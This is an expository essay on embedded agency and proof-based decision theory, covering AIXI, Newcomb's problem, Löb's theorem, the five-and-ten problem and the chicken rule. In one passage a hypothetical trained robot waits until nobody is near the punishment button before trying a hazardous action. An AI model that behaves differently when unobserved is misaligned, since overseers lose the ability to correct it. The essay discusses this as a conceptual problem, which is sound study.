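# Agents without an explicit boundary: decisions by proof under a universal prior over programs

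## AIXI and the boundary between agent and environment

Most mathematical models of decision-making divide the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which returns observations in response. The best-known general model of this kind is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI maximizes expected reward over all environments that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. It lies outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels for actions and observations. A robot or a person, by contrast, is made of the same matter as its surroundings, which can damage or alter it.

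Around 2014 Abram Demski, a researcher on the mathematical foundations of agency, sketched a design with no interface between agent and environment. One program computes a whole universe, including any agents in it, and the agent chooses by searching for proofs of what its choice implies. Demski took one component from AIXI, a weighting of all programs by their length, and most of the rest from mathematical logic.

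### Programs and their weights

A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads and carries out. Some machines, called universal, can imitate any other machine when given a suitable program. We fix one universal machine, U. Anything a computer can compute has a program on U, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits.

The length of a string's shortest description measures how simple the string is. Hutter (2007) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a string of one million ones is simple because a few words describe it, while a random string has no description much shorter than itself. A string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

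In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this measure into probabilities. Imagine feeding U with the results of fair coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program p is 2 to the power of −ℓ(p), so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The universal prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

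The asterisk stands for whatever the program prints after x. U must also be chosen so that no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

A toy machine with only three programs shows the arithmetic.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 01010101… |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 00000000… |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0101, then 1s forever |

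The output 0101 rules out program B. A and C both fit it, and A has eight times the weight of C, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. If the next symbol is 1 instead, A is ruled out and C has all the remaining weight. The universal prior works the same way with infinitely many programs.

Solomonoff's prior predicts well on any sequence that a program can print. Its error on each symbol is 1 minus the probability it assigned to that symbol in advance. Hutter shows that the squares of these errors, summed over the whole sequence, never exceed ½ ln 2 times the sequence's complexity, which is the length in bits of its shortest program. If that program is 100 bits long, the limit is about 35 however long the sequence runs, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

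No program can compute the prior exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything further and no general method can identify them. A program can approximate the prior from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding up the weights it finds. Functions that can be approximated this way are called lower semicomputable.

The weights also depend, to a limited degree, on the choice of U. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) restates the standard result that switching to a different universal machine changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. If a 10-bit program lets the new machine imitate the old one, the switch lowers 2 to the power of −K by at most a factor of 1,024 for any string.

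### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent sends an action, a_k, and the environment returns a percept, e_k, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r_k. Hutter lets every environment be a program q that reads actions and prints percepts, and gives it the weight 2 to the power of −ℓ(q). AIXI then chooses:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

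The formula is easiest to read from the right. The symbols a_{1:m} and e_{1:m} stand for all actions and all percepts from the first cycle to the last one that counts, cycle m. The innermost sum adds the weights of the environment programs that print exactly these percepts when they read exactly these actions. The first k − 1 cycles have already happened, so a program that contradicts them contributes nothing, and this is all that learning amounts to in AIXI. The bracket holds the rewards still to come. Each remaining Σ averages over the percepts that might arrive, each max picks the best action for the situation that would then have arisen, and arg max returns the action with which the best plan begins. (A proper average would divide by the total weight of the surviving programs, but that number is the same for every action and cannot change the choice.)

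Suppose one cycle remains and two environment programs fit the past. The first is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The second is 5 bits long and gives 0 for left and 3 for right. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so left scores 4/32, right scores 3/32, and AIXI goes left. If an earlier percept had ruled out the shorter program, AIXI would go right.

The interface enters this rule as the input and output of the environment program q. The program takes actions as input, in the second argument of U(q, a_{1:m}), and outputs only percepts. The rule uses only these percepts and the length of q. The program may simulate galaxies and computers to compute its next percept, but the simulation affects AIXI's choice only through the percepts q outputs.

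Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under this prior, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. The value of this guarantee therefore depends on how good the prior is. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) recount a result by Jan Leike and Hutter in which a badly chosen U puts most of the weight on environments that give zero reward forever after any departure from some fixed policy. If that policy earns a tolerable reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that its actual environment would not have punished it for doing so.

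### What the interface assumes

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that write to each other on shared tapes. Each also has a private work tape, which he describes as "mutually inaccessible". The environment can therefore send AIXI unfavorable input but cannot alter the calculation that responds to it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) bases a character called Alexei on AIXI. Alexei stands outside his world, unlike a second character, Emmy, who is part of hers.

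The assumption enters the decision rule through the max operators, which represent AIXI's own future choices. These operators are part of the formula and lie outside every program q, so the later maximizations go ahead as planned whatever q describes.

A separate limitation is that AIXI's environments are all lower semicomputable and AIXI is not, so no environment in the class contains an exact AIXI. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AIXI cannot consider itself or other AIXI agents as part of the environment. A computable agent can still fall outside its own class. Hutter's computable variant AIXItl needs about t·2^l steps per cycle, but it considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle.

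#### The anvil

Suppose a robot runs an approximation of AIXI and holds an anvil over the computer that does its calculations. (Exact AIXI would need infinite computing power, so the problem concerns physical machines that approximate it.) The robot evaluates dropping the anvil using the environment programs that fit its past observations and actions. These programs can describe the anvil and the computer in as much detail as the data support, and they can predict that the camera will go dark. But each program still takes actions as input after the impact, and the formula still supplies the best ones. It has no term for the loss of the hardware that computes the maximum.

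*The Problem with AIXI* presents the case as a dialogue between "Rob B", who gives arguments from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and some of his own, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia suggests a scanner that passes over the agent's transistors and reports their states as percepts, so that the agent can learn how its hardware works. Rob B answers that AIXI could predict every reading of the scanner and would still treat its future actions as the result of updating on its present memories. Its hypothesis space does not include the possibility that a blow could corrupt those memories and, with them, its later choices. He admits that it is hard to say what AIXI would expect to see after the blow, though an agent that has only ever seen a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing one.

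AIXI has hypotheses on which its experience ends. An environment program may stop printing, and Meulemans and colleagues note that one can interpret the missing probability as the agent's death. No reward arrives after that point, so an agent that would otherwise receive positive rewards would avoid death if it predicted it. But it may not predict it, because no agent's record contains its own death, and a program that reproduces the whole record and then stops when the anvil lands will usually need extra bits to specify when to stop.

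Experience could teach an approximation of AIXI to be careful, if it has time to learn before it fails permanently. Hutter notes that a robot with failing parts performs worse and receives less reward, so a robot that maximizes reward has a reason to maintain itself. He adds that a robot may run perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then shut down for good, with too little time to learn. He concludes that such robots need some built-in ability to survive, just as animals have reflexes and, in some species, a protected childhood.

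Xia takes the reply further, suggesting that trainers could lower the reward a little each time the robot starts to lift the anvil, or attach magnets to its circuits to show it which hardware changes slow which limb. After eight such dangers, a predictor as good as AIXI should recognize the ninth. Rob B has several objections. The robot learns what its trainers will punish, and they won't punish a hazard they overlook, even if it would destroy the robot. The robot may also notice that punishment always follows a hand moving towards a button, and try the cliff edge once nobody is near the button. And if tampering with its memory makes it forget the tampering, it learns nothing.

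These exchanges contain no theorem or experiment, so they provide little evidence about how often a trained approximation would destroy itself. Training plausibly works for dangers with gradual warning signs, such as the rising heat near a volcano. It works much less well when the first mistake is fatal. Training does not add the missing hypothesis in either case, and the agent's caution depends on the rewards that its trainers happened to give.

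#### A copy in the environment

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Because the agents are identical and in identical positions, they make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each.

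Meulemans and colleagues call AIXI a decoupled agent because its prior covers only environments and it treats its own policy as independent of them. Suppose it assigns probability p to the other player cooperating. Then cooperation has an expected payoff of 2p, and defection has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defection is better by 1 for every p, so AIXI defects. The other player is a copy that does the same calculation and also defects, so each receives 1.

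The calculation relies on environment programs that determine the other player's move without reading the agent's current action. AIXI's class also contains mirror programs, which read the action and return the same move. If these held more than half of the total weight, AIXI would cooperate in a single round with these payoffs, because it would treat its action as controlling the twin's. Repeated play may not provide evidence for the mirror programs. If two copies defect in every round, the record fits a mirror program and "the other player always defects" equally well.

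If both players are exact AIXI agents, the true environment is outside the class of environments that each agent considers. Meulemans and colleagues point out that analyses which assume the true environment is in the class then no longer apply. Rob B adds that AIXI cannot reason from its twin's computations to its own, whereas a person who watches others suffer brain damage can draw conclusions about a group of minds that includes his own.

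Later authors have enlarged the class to include agents like AIXI by using reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. This fixes the computability problem and can leave the channels for actions and percepts in place. Demski's design removes those channels, so it needs another way to connect an action with its results.

### Formal theories, soundness and self-reference

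The connection comes from proof. A formal theory consists of a precise language, axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which is about the natural numbers. Its axioms state, among other things, that every number has a successor, that x + 0 = x, and that x plus the successor of y equals the successor of x + y. Other axioms allow proof by induction.

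Hutter defines a proof as a sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by the rules. In a proof that 1 + 1 = 2, S means "the successor of", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. The axiom about successors gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), and the axiom about zero turns S0 + 0 into S0, so the right-hand side becomes SS0. A program can check such a sequence mechanically, so it can go through all finite strings in order of length and pick out the proofs. It will eventually find a proof of any provable sentence, but it may search forever if there is none, so an agent that relies on the search needs a time limit.

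Peano arithmetic can also describe programs, because one number can encode a program and another can encode every step of its run. "This program outputs 5" then becomes the claim that some number encodes a complete run of the program ending in 5. Whenever such a claim is true, Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking each step of the run. However, it cannot prove every true claim that a program never stops.

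A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound theory is always consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" therefore gives a theory that is consistent but unsound. Someone who studies an agent from outside can assume that the agent's theory is sound and reason from there, but the agent cannot prove this assumption within the theory.

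An agent that wants to prove something about its own choice must also be able to refer to itself. A program can contain its complete source code through a technique called quining. An English version is: write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Following this instruction reproduces it. Such a program has one part that stores the text of the other as data, and another that rebuilds the full source from that data, using it once as a quotation and once as instructions. The program can pass the result to a proof search instead of printing it. The same construction works for formulas. *fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, constructs for any formula ψ a formula φ that is provably equivalent to ψ applied to φ's own code. The program calculates its source,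 so it doesn't need a sensor such as Xia's scanner.

### Demski's proposal

In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, described an agent that acts on proofs of the form "if I do this, that follows". He credited the underlying ideas to Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Vladimir Nesov and himself, and suggested that "programs trying to influence a larger program that they are embedded in" might describe our own situation. Demski made his proposal in a comment on this post. The forum dates the post to 24 August 2017, but the post and comment both date from about 2014, since pages linking to the post go back to November 2014 and the forum showed the comments as eleven years old in October 2025.

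Demski takes a prior over all programs and lets each program stand for a whole universe, with no special interface between it and the agent, so nobody has to specify where in a universe the agent is. The agent spends a limited time searching for proofs that taking a particular action implies at least a certain expected utility, then takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility. Any program that it can prove equivalent to itself counts as a copy, because whatever follows from the agent choosing an action also follows from the copy choosing it. This setup has no percepts or reward channel, so the designer must specify each program's utility directly, which Demski calls "a non-obvious procedure".

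## Choosing actions by what they provably imply

Demski's agent considers infinitely many programs at once, but how it chooses is easier to follow with a single world program whose code the agent knows. Slepnev analyzed this case in 2010, building on a theory Wei Dai had proposed a year earlier.

### Outputs and their logical consequences

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and an input, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other output Z. Running S to find its output doesn't help, because the question is what S should be.

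Any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and the effects are easy to trace by following the program's run from there. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. His wider class, the logical consequences, also includes effects on programs that never call S. For example, a program may call S′, a subroutine with different code that always gives the same output as S. The choice of Y for S then affects that program too, and it still does in part if S′ always returns only the first bit of S's output.

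Dai treats the physical universe as a program with S embedded in it. If an AI has preferences about how that program runs, it can pick the output whose logical consequences it likes best. The theory became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT, because the AI does not use its input to rule out programs and reweight the rest. The AI may ignore a program only if the AI's output on that input makes no difference to how the program runs.

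Dai's theory depends on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates how likely each consequence of an output is, but he leaves how to build it as an open problem. Slepnev filled this gap for simple cases with a search for proofs.

### Slepnev's algorithm

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, models the agent and its universe as two functions that take no input, agent() and world(). agent() returns a whole number that stands for an action, and world() calls agent() and returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both functions, and nothing about the situation is random or hidden. The task is to write agent() so that world() returns as high a value as possible, for many different worlds and without knowing in advance which one it will face.

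Slepnev's agent works as follows:

1. It goes through all proofs up to a fixed maximum length.
2. It keeps every proof whose conclusion has the form "agent() = A implies world() = U", for any action A and any utility U.
3. When the search ends, it finds the largest U among these conclusions and returns the A that goes with it.

If the search turns up no such proof, the agent needs a default, such as a random action or zero.

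The agent reasons about world() without running it. Since world() calls agent(), an agent that ran world() would start a second copy of itself, which would run world() again, and so on forever.

The search is far too slow to be practical. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^130 strings of length 100, and a proof about even a small program may well be longer than 100 symbols. Slepnev aimed to show that such an agent is possible in principle.

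#### Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's example is a standard puzzle in decision theory, which Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, traces to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A person sees $1,000 in a transparent box next to an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty.

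Two established theories disagree about what she should do. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what she should expect if she learns that she will take it. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so the theory recommends taking only that box. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. The contents are already fixed, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever they are, so this theory recommends taking both. Kocurek sides with causal decision theory.

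In Slepnev's model the predictor is perfect and simply calls agent(). Action 1 is taking the opaque box and action 2 is taking both. With the variables renamed, the world program is:

```
world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    clear  = 1,000
    return opaque, plus clear if agent() = 2
```

The proof of what action 1 implies starts by assuming that agent() = 1. The condition "agent() = 2" then fails in both places where it occurs, so the opaque box holds 1,000,000, the agent gets nothing from the transparent one, and world() = 1,000,000. If agent() = 2 is assumed instead, the opaque box holds 0, the agent also takes the 1,000, and world() = 1,000. Both proofs are short because neither depends on how agent() works inside. The agent finds them, compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, and returns 1. When world() runs, both of its calls to agent() return 1, so world() returns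 1,000,000.

### Why the false premises do no harm

The agent is a deterministic program that returns only one action, but it considers what follows from each possible action, so all but one of its premises are false. In ordinary logic, a false premise implies every statement. If agent() = 1, the sentence "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000" is therefore true. An agent that found a proof of this sentence would take both boxes and receive 1,000.

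Suppose the agent found such a proof and no proof of a higher payoff. It would return 2, which would make the premise true. The world program would then return 1,000, so the agent would have proved a false statement. A sound theory proves no false statements, so the search cannot find this proof.

Whichever action the agent returns, returning it makes the premise of the winning implication true. The conclusion is then also true, so the agent receives exactly the largest U it found. In Newcomb's problem, the easy proof about action 1 guarantees that this U is at least 1,000,000. Action 2 would bring only 1,000, so the agent must return 1.

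The agent also cannot prove a falsely low value here. If it proved that agent() = 2 implies world() = 500, it could combine this with the proof of 1,000 and conclude that agent() is not 2. In a few more lines, it could derive that agent() = 2 implies a utility of a billion. It would then return 2, which the previous argument excludes. As long as the length limit leaves room for those extra lines, each action has only one provable value. The actions the agent rejects therefore look like consistent possibilities throughout its search, although they are not.

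Longer proofs do show that agent() is not 2. One is a complete record of the agent's run, which ends with the output 1. But this record has to include every step of the search, so it is too long for the search to reach.

The agent cannot use this reasoning itself to rule out action 2 early. It can find the two easy proofs, but to conclude that it will return 1, it would also need to know that no other proof gives a higher utility for action 2. A commenter on Slepnev's post points out that this is guaranteed only if the agent's theory is consistent, which the agent cannot prove. The reasoning also depends on the search finding the easy proofs. If the search misses one, the agent can be misled by a spurious proof, whose implication about an action holds only because the agent does not take that action.

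### A world program with no input for the action

Unlike AIXI's environment programs, Slepnev's world() does not take the agent's action as input. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, calls it a constant program because its code alone determines its output. Replacing each call to agent() with the agent's own code leaves nothing in world() to mark where the decision enters.

Nesov argues that an agent can control a number that is already fixed, because the agent does not know the number and usually cannot work it out directly. Sentences such as "agent() = 1" are unusual because the agent can make them true by acting, though it normally cannot infer whether they are true. Everything that follows from such a sentence becomes true with it, including facts about the output of world(). Nesov calls a pair of implications such as "action 1 gives 1,000,000 and action 2 gives 1,000" a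 moral argument for action 1, because proving the pair justifies taking that action.

Nesov then changes the example so that the predictor in world2() runs agent2(), a program that always returns the same output as agent() but whose code may look nothing like it. Only the line about taking the transparent box still calls agent(). Someone who assumes the agent controls only that visible call will conclude that it controls its action and has no influence on the prediction. A third version, world3(action), makes this mistake even easier to make because it takes the action as an explicit input, while agent2() still makes the prediction. He recommends replacing the input with agent() and then inferring every dependence from scratch, ignoring where the input was.

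The remaining call to agent() can also be replaced, so that the world program uses agent1() for the choice and agent2() for the prediction. An agent that can prove both programs equal to itself will reason as before and take one box. Nesov writes that "a priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere", and that part of its work is to discover how its decision affects the world.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) compares proof search with an attempt to formalize UDT as a graph. The graph would need one node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to everything that depends on it. Nobody has a general method for drawing such a graph from a description of a world made of molecules, or for recognizing the same algorithm written in another programming language. The method would also have to handle an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite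 otherwise, so finding exact copies is not enough. Proof search needs no graph, because a long enough search will find any proof that connects the agent's output to the utility, however the world contains the agent.

This makes the definition very short, but recognizing the agent is still difficult because it now has to be done through proofs. If agent2() is an obscure program, a proof that it matches agent() may far exceed any practical length limit, or may not exist in the theory. The agent then has no basis for taking the predictor into account.

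### Substituting each action at the call

In a comment on Nesov's post, Drahflow suggested a simpler method that needs no proofs. The agent could simulate the world once for each action, with that action in place of the call to agent(), and return the action with the highest payoff. For Slepnev's world(), the simulations give payoffs of 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2.

Simulation and proof search agree when the world depends on the agent only through the outputs of calls that the agent can identify. Simulating the world with action A in place of those calls then shows what world() returns if agent() = A, and one can turn the record of the simulation's steps into a proof of that implication. A long enough proof search finds the same values, but much more slowly. In the discussion under Slepnev's post, a commenter who asked about this was told that proof search adds "not much"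 in such cases.

Nesov replied to Drahflow by pointing to world2(). Let m be the amount in the opaque box, which depends on agent2().

| Action | Value if the agent substitutes at the visible call | Value that the agent can prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1, opaque box only | m | 1,000,000 |
| 2, both boxes | m + 1,000 | 1,000 |

Substitution leaves agent2() unchanged, so m is the same in both rows and action 2 is better by 1,000. An agent that follows this calculation takes both boxes. Then agent2() also returns 2, so m is 0 and the agent receives 1,000. AIXI makes the same mistake when it defects against its twin in the prisoner's dilemma. The proof search, however, can use the fact that agent2() equals agent(), so it sets m to 1,000,000 in the first row and to 0 in the second.

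Neither method is guaranteed to succeed in a world that reacts to more than the agent's output. A world program could inspect the source code of agent(), or count the steps it takes, and give one particular design a payoff of zero. No agent does well in every world of this kind, and Slepnev limits his claim to worlds that depend only on what agent() returns.

Even within that limit, predictive power can put the agent at a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game devised by Slepnev in which a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent is a very good predictor and writes 9. The agent can simulate the person fully, so it proves that writing 1 earns $1 and writing any higher number earns nothing. It therefore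 writes 1, the best choice available in this world program. The person does better because she relies on a general belief about such agents and writes 9 without predicting the agent's answer.

### Whether an implication is a counterfactual

People who deliberate ask what would happen if they did something, and an implication may not answer that question. A well-known example appears in the discussion of the post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is true, given that somebody shot Kennedy, but "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" may well be false. Slepnev's implications are weaker than either sentence, because they are true whenever their premise is false. One can object that an agent that ranks its actions by such implications has not considered alternatives at all.

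A commenter, torekp, raised a version of this objection under Slepnev's post. He argued that the everyday idea of what someone could do rests on physical laws. Under the gas laws, for example, doubling the temperature of a gas at constant volume would double its pressure, even if nobody ever heats it. Another commenter, Benja, replied that he had once hoped to model decisions this way, by taking the physical state of the world at the moment of choice, swapping in a version of the agent that decides differently, and calculating what happens next. The results are well defined, but in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the swap changes only one of the two players, so the method leads to defection.

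torekp replied that logical counterfactuals should supplement the physical kind and should not replace it. For people this is hard to dispute. They do not have their own source code, and they can suppose that they will act differently without contradicting anything they know.

If an agent has its full source code, the output of agent() is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible premise a counterpossible. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and presumably could not have been fish. On the orthodox theory, every counterpossible is true, so "if whales were fish, their behaviour would differ" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is" are both true. Likewise, every prediction about the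 utility of an action that agent() does not return would be true, just as with plain implication. Replacing implications with standard counterfactuals would therefore not help the agent choose.

Kocurek argues that the problem arises only under the strong assumption that the agent is certain which function it computes and holds this fixed whatever it supposes. Otherwise, it can suppose that it is a different kind of agent, which is an ordinary possibility. Slepnev's agent has its own code, so it cannot easily suppose this. Kocurek believes that a theory of counterpossibles can handle the remaining cases, but he leaves open which theory is best. The main text of *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* is more pessimistic, arguing that anyone who reasons far enough about an incoherent world will reach a contradiction.

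Slepnev's procedure can work without such a theory. It needs the implication for the chosen action to be true, which the agent's choice ensures, but it doesn't need a true account of what each rejected action would have led to. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes the opaque box and receives 1,000,000 without anyone having to settle what would have happened if this deterministic program had returned something else.

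This reply is correct, but it guarantees only that the agent gets what it expects. A commenter on Slepnev's post showed how an agent can act on true implications and still choose badly. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if agent() = 1 and 5 otherwise. The agent gets probabilities from a module, as in Dai's design, instead of searching for proofs. The module assigns 99% probability to both "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5". The agent therefore returns 2 and receives 5, when returning 1 would have given it 1,000. Both implications are true, the first because its premise is false.

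Slepnev's agent avoids this trap because it collects every proof up to the limit. One of them shows directly from the code of world() that action 1 yields 1,000, so the agent receives at least that much. How well it chooses therefore depends on which implications it can prove, not just on which are true. Slepnev concluded from the example that the difference between truth and provability may be the heart of decision theory.

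The procedure fails when applied to another agent's choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns Low, in a world where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Peano arithmetic easily proves that this program never returns Medium, so it also proves that returning Medium implies a utility of 3. A proof search may therefore pick Medium as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that implication is not obviously the right way to formalize counterfactual reasoning. Slepnev had already restricted his claim to counterfactuals about oneself, which are all an agent needs to choose its own action.

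Demski made a similar point about the term "logical causality", which Slepnev used in the title of his later post. In a comment on cousin_it's post, Demski wrote that the term suggests an ability to answer any mathematical "what if", such as what would follow if π were 3, but the procedure handles only suppositions about the agent's own actions. A proof search can do nothing useful with π = 3 because Peano arithmetic can refute that premise in a short proof, so the premise provably implies every utility. Suppositions about the agent's own action are informative only while the agent has no proof of what it will do.

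In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski later argued instead that an agent's expectation of what would happen if it took an action should equal its expectation conditional on taking that action. Otherwise, a bettor could offer it a set of bets that it is certain to lose. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer, and it too requires the agent to be uncertain about its own action. A conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so it is undefined for any action the agent is certain not to take.

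## Self-reference and misleading proofs

An agent that has its own source code can prove statements about what it will choose, and finding such a proof sometimes causes it to make that choice. The agent can then get a poor payoff even though its theory is sound and its reasoning is valid. Whether this happens depends on how the agent searches for proofs and when it stops.

### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "Peano arithmetic proves φ". The sentence □φ → φ then means that if Peano arithmetic proves φ, φ is true. Anyone who considers Peano arithmetic sound will accept this for every φ. The logician Martin Löb showed that Peano arithmetic itself can prove it only for sentences φ that it already proves. With PA for Peano arithmetic and ⊢ for "proves", the theorem is:

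$$\text{if}\quad PA\vdash \Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,\quad\text{then}\quad PA\vdash\varphi$$

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Then adding ¬φ to PA's axioms gives a consistent theory, since only a PA proof of φ could make the addition contradictory. The enlarged theory proves ¬φ, so it also proves ¬□φ, which means that PA does not prove φ. This is equivalent to the enlarged theory being consistent, so the theory proves its own consistency. But Gödel's theorem, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states for a broad class of theories, applies to the enlarged theory, so a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. PA must therefore prove φ.

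Let φ be "the agent takes action a". Suppose PA can show from the agent's code that a proof of φ would lead the agent, by whatever route, to take a. Then, by Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, and the agent takes a. The argument does not require a to be a good action.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either five dollars or ten, and the world program pays it the amount it takes. The agent has the code of both the world and itself. Let A be the agent's action and U the payoff.

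Suppose the agent can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of some sentence stops only if a proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether PA proves that sentence. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one for which PA proves that the action leads to that payoff. It tries 5 first for taking five, and 0 first for taking ten. Then it takes the action with the higher stored payoff.

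Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, derives the agent's choice by reasoning inside PA. Adapted to this agent, the derivation runs as follows:

1. If A = five, then U = 5. This follows from the code of the world.
2. PA proves line 1, and the agent tries 5 first for taking five, so it stores 5 for that action.
3. Assume that PA proves A = five.
4. Then PA also proves A ≠ ten, because the agent takes only one action.
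5. Then PA proves "A = ten implies U = 0", because a false premise implies everything.
6. The agent tries 0 first for taking ten, so it stores 0 for that action and never checks 10.
7. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes five.
8. Lines 3 to 7 together prove □(A = five) → A = five.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = five.

Since PA is sound, the agent does take five dollars. The proof in line 5 is spurious because the agent does not take ten.

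Lines 2 and 6 depend on the search order. Without information about that order, PA might prove that a proof exists, but not that the agent will use it before any other. Benson-Tilsen points out that these steps cannot always work, because otherwise a similar derivation would show that the agent takes ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

### The chicken rule

Nesov worked out a remedy in April 2011, which he put as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built it into an agent that uses the oracle to find out what a theory S, such as PA, can prove:

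1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, it finds a payoff u such that S proves "A = a implies U = u". If some action has no such payoff, the agent gives up.
3. It returns the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe". He uses two lemmas to show that the agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

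**Lemma 1.** S proves the usual payoffs, 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, from the code of the world alone.

**Lemma 2.** S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved that taking one box implies a payoff of 42. The payoff cannot be both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would also prove that the agent does not take one box. By step 1, the agent would then take one box at once, so S would have proved a falsehood, which is impossible because S is sound.

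If S is sound, the agent never acts on step 1, but having that rule in its code is enough to keep spurious payoffs out of step 2. The rule also blocks the derivation for five and ten dollars. Once PA proves A ≠ ten in line 4, the agent takes ten, so line 7 no longer follows.

Slepnev values this model because it gives a clear meaning to "optimal" in a deterministic world. The agent returns whichever action S proves optimal, if there is one. His 2010 agent needed a limit on proof length, an arbitrary constant that nobody can derive from the world program. The oracle removes that constant, but the agent still gives up when some action has no provable payoff. Slepnev says this often happens in games between players whose positions differ.

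Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unattractive because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether such an agent would delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested instead giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that the theory could not exclude any action. Slepnev replied that copies of the agent would then need to make the same random choices, which is unrealistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

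### How the search order decides the outcome

Benson-Tilsen also worked out what agents without an explicit chicken rule do when they search in a known order. In worlds that depend only on the agent's action, and where PA can prove each action's payoff, the choice depends on only two numbers for each action, its true payoff and the first payoff the agent tries for it.

With two actions, the agent takes the worse one exactly when that action's true payoff and the first payoff the agent tries for it are both higher than the first payoff the agent tries for the better action.

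| First payoff tried for taking five | First payoff tried for taking ten | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | five |
| 0 | 1 | ten |
| 10 | 10 | ten |

In the second row, PA proves that the agent will not take five, and the agent stores a spurious payoff of 0 for taking five. This is harmless because the agent still takes ten.

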